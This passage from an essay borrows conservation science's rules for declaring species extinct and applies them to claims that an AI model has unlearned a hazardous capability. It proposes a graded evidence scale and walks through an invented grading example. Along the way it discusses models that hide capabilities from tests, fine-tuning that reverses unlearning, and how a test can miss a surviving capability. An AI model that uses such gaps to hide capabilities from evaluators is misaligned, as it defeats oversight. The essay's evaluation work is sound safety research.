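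In August 2014 a ranger spotted a live snail in a rarely visited part of the atoll. Seven turned up there, including juveniles. By then that year's report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had mentioned the supposed extinction, as Madhusoodanan notes in *Snail Revival Raises Peer Review Debate*. The journal published an editorial acknowledging that the claim was wrong, but it did not retract the paper, because it saw neither misconduct nor honest error such as a miscalculation. That seems fair, since a reasonable inference can turn out to be false. But Retraction Watch reported in *At a snail's pace* (2014) that the paper's abstract page had no correction, only a link to the editorial further down among the articles that cited it.

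The harm to the snail itself is harder to judge. It was officially extinct for five years, and species with that status seldom receive protection. Gerlach describes the surviving snails as one tiny population. *Is Bocourt's Terrific Skink Really So Terrific?* cites a review of 351 rediscovered species, most of which were still acutely threatened.

A hazardous capability that survives can still cause harm. A developer who wrongly believes it is gone may switch off the filters and monitoring that contained it, or publish the model's weights, which nobody can recall once others have copied them.

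### The cost of never declaring

Refusing to declare anything extinct would avoid these mistakes but cause others. In their 2017 framework, Akçakaya and Keith list inefficient use of resources and underestimated extinction rates among the harms of treating extinct species as living. Roberts and colleagues say that the supposed rediscovery of the ivory-billed woodpecker diverted conservation funds. They also suspect that declaring a popular species extinct can be politically awkward, which delays the decision. Mongabay's *Species confirmed extinct in 2025* (2025) reports that the slender-billed curlew was officially declared extinct only in 2025, although the last undisputed photograph of one dates from 1995.

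If nobody ever accepted that unlearning had worked, thorough removal would get the same verdict as easy suppression, so developers would have little reason to attempt it. They would also have to keep every safeguard running indefinitely, including filters that sometimes block harmless questions.

### When another search isn't worth its cost

People who eradicate invasive plants must eventually stop looking for survivors. In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) call it fanciful to be sure that a plant is gone, because surveys miss plants and seeds persist in the soil. Managers often stop when the chance that the plant survives falls below an arbitrary 5% or 1%. Regan and colleagues instead recommend stopping when the expected costs of looking outweigh the expected benefits.

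In a simple version of this rule, a survey has a probability d of finding a surviving population, and finding it averts a loss L. The managers should stop when

P(present) × d × L < cost of one survey.

Suppose the plant is initially as likely to be extinct as not, each survey costs 1, and d, the chance that a survey finds the plant if it survives, is 0.2. After n failed surveys, the probability that the plant survives is 0.8ⁿ/(0.8ⁿ + 1).

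| Loss if they wrongly stop | Failed surveys before stopping | Probability of survival then |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 24 | 0.47% |
| 100,000 | 45 | 0.0044% |

A fixed 5% threshold would require 14 failed surveys in every case, which is too many for the smallest loss and too few for the others. Each failed survey cuts the odds of survival by a fifth, so a loss 100 times as large requires only 21 more surveys.

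These numbers depend on knowing d. If d is actually 0.05, the probability of survival after 24 failures is still 23%, and a loss of 1,000 justifies 76 surveys. *Optimal eradication* also uses an estimate of how long the plant persists, since seeds die over time, but a capability in a frozen model does not weaken over time.

*Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* notes that detectability and persistence are often hard to estimate, so it predicts survival from the pattern of past sightings instead. That method won't work for a frozen model.

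The surveys must also fail independently of one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a surviving capability is hidden from every test of the kind in use. With a loss of 1,000, the rule would stop testing after 23 failures, one fewer than before, but the probability of survival would still be 9.5% and the expected loss 95. Repeating the same test would no longer be worthwhile, but a different test that could find half of the surviving capabilities would avert an expected loss of about 48. Testers can therefore use the rule to decide when to abandon one kind of search, but not to justify a declaration of extinction.

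### A graded scale for erasure claims

The proposed scale below adapts the Red List's approach for unlearned capabilities. Each grade includes the requirements of the one before it.

| Evidence | Not elicited | Possibly extinct | Extinct within a stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and success criterion | A written definition and a rule for judging successes | A finite list of facts or tasks, fixed before testing | A statement of what the comparison model did not learn |
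| Access and effort | Prompts, samples and settings | At least one test that goes beyond prompting | At least the access and effort available to the people the claim covers |
| Detection probability | May be unknown | An estimate from models that hide the capability | A lower confidence limit in place of the best estimate |
| Controls | None | Models with the capability and models that never learned it | Controls similar to the tested model in size and training |
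| Bound | An upper limit on the success rate for the sampled prompts | A probability of extinction of at least 50% | A probability above a threshold based on costs, and no greater success than the comparison model within a stated margin |
| Independent kinds of test | One | Two that are likely to fail for different reasons | Every available kind that falls within the scope |
| Removal mechanism | None | A reason to expect removal | Evidence that the method reached every known form of the capability |
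| Events that reopen the case | A valid success | A new elicitation method or further training of the model | A fixed review date |

The lowest grade reports only what happened during testing, so it needs no estimate of the probability that the capability survives. It is still more informative than saying that a model "has forgotten" something, because readers can see how hard the testers tried.

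The mechanism row uses terms adapted from the threats model. Here P(local) is the probability that the method removes a capability where it takes effect, and P(spatial) is the probability that it reached every form of the capability, including other languages and related facts. Training a model to refuse questions has a very low P(local). Retraining the model from scratch without the material has a P(local) close to 1, and most of the doubt is about documents that the developer overlooked.

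The people who make these estimates shouldn't know the test results, so that the two sources of evidence stay separate. As in the Red List, the lower probability would decide the grade. This rule gives up the advantage of using the mechanism as a prior in Bayes' theorem, but it means that strong test results can't make up for weak reasons to trust the method, or vice versa.

Declarations should be reviewed more often than every five years, because people keep inventing ways to elicit hidden capabilities. Developers should also post any reversal at the top of the original declaration, so that readers don't miss it, as readers of the snail paper could.

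### Grading an invented claim

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a language model and announces that the model "no longer knows" a restricted industrial process. As evidence, the company reports that the model failed on all 3,000 prompts drawn at random from a large collection. With 95% confidence, the average success rate over that collection is below 0.1%. But nobody has measured how often such prompts would expose a hidden capability, so the evidence supports only a declaration of "not elicited".

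The company then breaks the process into 40 facts and builds two sets of 20 control models. One set has learned the facts but is built to hide them, and the other never learned them. Prompting exposes 12 of the 20 models that hide the facts. A relearning test, which trains the models on unrelated facts, exposes five of the remaining eight. Together, the two tests catch 17 of the 20 and wrongly flag one of the 20 models that never learned the facts.

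The released model passes both tests. Starting from even odds, the probability that the capability survives is

0.15/(0.15 + 0.95) = 14%.

But 20 controls give only a rough estimate of the detection probability. At the 95% confidence limit, the tests would miss 34% of hidden capabilities instead of 15%, and the probability of survival would be 27%, so the tests support a probability of extinction of about 73%.

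The company had used a method that scrambles the model's internal activity on the topic, and others have reversed such methods with further training. Suppose independent reviewers put P(local) at a generous 0.6 and P(spatial) at 0.9. The product, 0.54, is lower than the figure from the tests, so the grade is based on it and the claim only just qualifies as "possibly extinct".

To try for the top grade, the company removes every document it can find about the process and retrains the model. The reviewers now put P(local) at 0.99 and P(spatial) at 0.95, for a product of 0.94. The company also builds 100 hidden controls of similar size, and its tests catch all of them. The miss rate could still be about 3%, so the tests support about a 97% probability of extinction.

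The lower figure, 94%, is enough if a false declaration would be nine times as bad as a missed one, but far from enough if it would be a thousand times as bad. In the first case, the company could declare the process extinct if the new model also does no better than its comparison model and meets the other requirements. The declaration would have to name the model version, the 40 facts and the languages, and state how many samples and training steps the tests covered.

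### A top grade that nobody can reach

No current unlearning method seems likely to earn the top grade for a large model with public weights. Che and colleagues undid the leading methods with brief fine-tuning. Retraining might do better, but it often costs too much, and 100 similar controls would multiply the expense. A critic could fairly say that a grade nobody can earn is useless or will tempt developers to weaken its requirements.

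Testers may be able to support a narrower claim, and it can still help someone make a decision. Suppose a company offers a model only through its own website and limits how many questions each customer can ask. A novelist may want to know whether those customers can get the model to recite her book. If the model is no more likely to do so than one that never saw the book, even after far more attempts than all the customers could make together, she has a useful answer. Whether someone with the weights could recover the text matters to her only if the weights leak. Testers with access to the weights can also directly calculate the probability that the model will produce a known passage, which makes this claim easier to check than one about a hazardous skill.

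Developers could abuse this flexibility by choosing a scope they know their model will pass. The scope therefore has to cover whatever intended users and likely attackers can do. A company that publishes its model's weights can't limit its claim to prompting, because anyone who downloads the model can also train it.

People may also repeat the word "extinct" without its scope. The developer could make that harder by putting the limits in the name of the grade, for example "extinct up to 10,000 prompts, no access to weights". The name is clumsy, but readers would know at once that the claim does not cover someone who can fine-tune the model.
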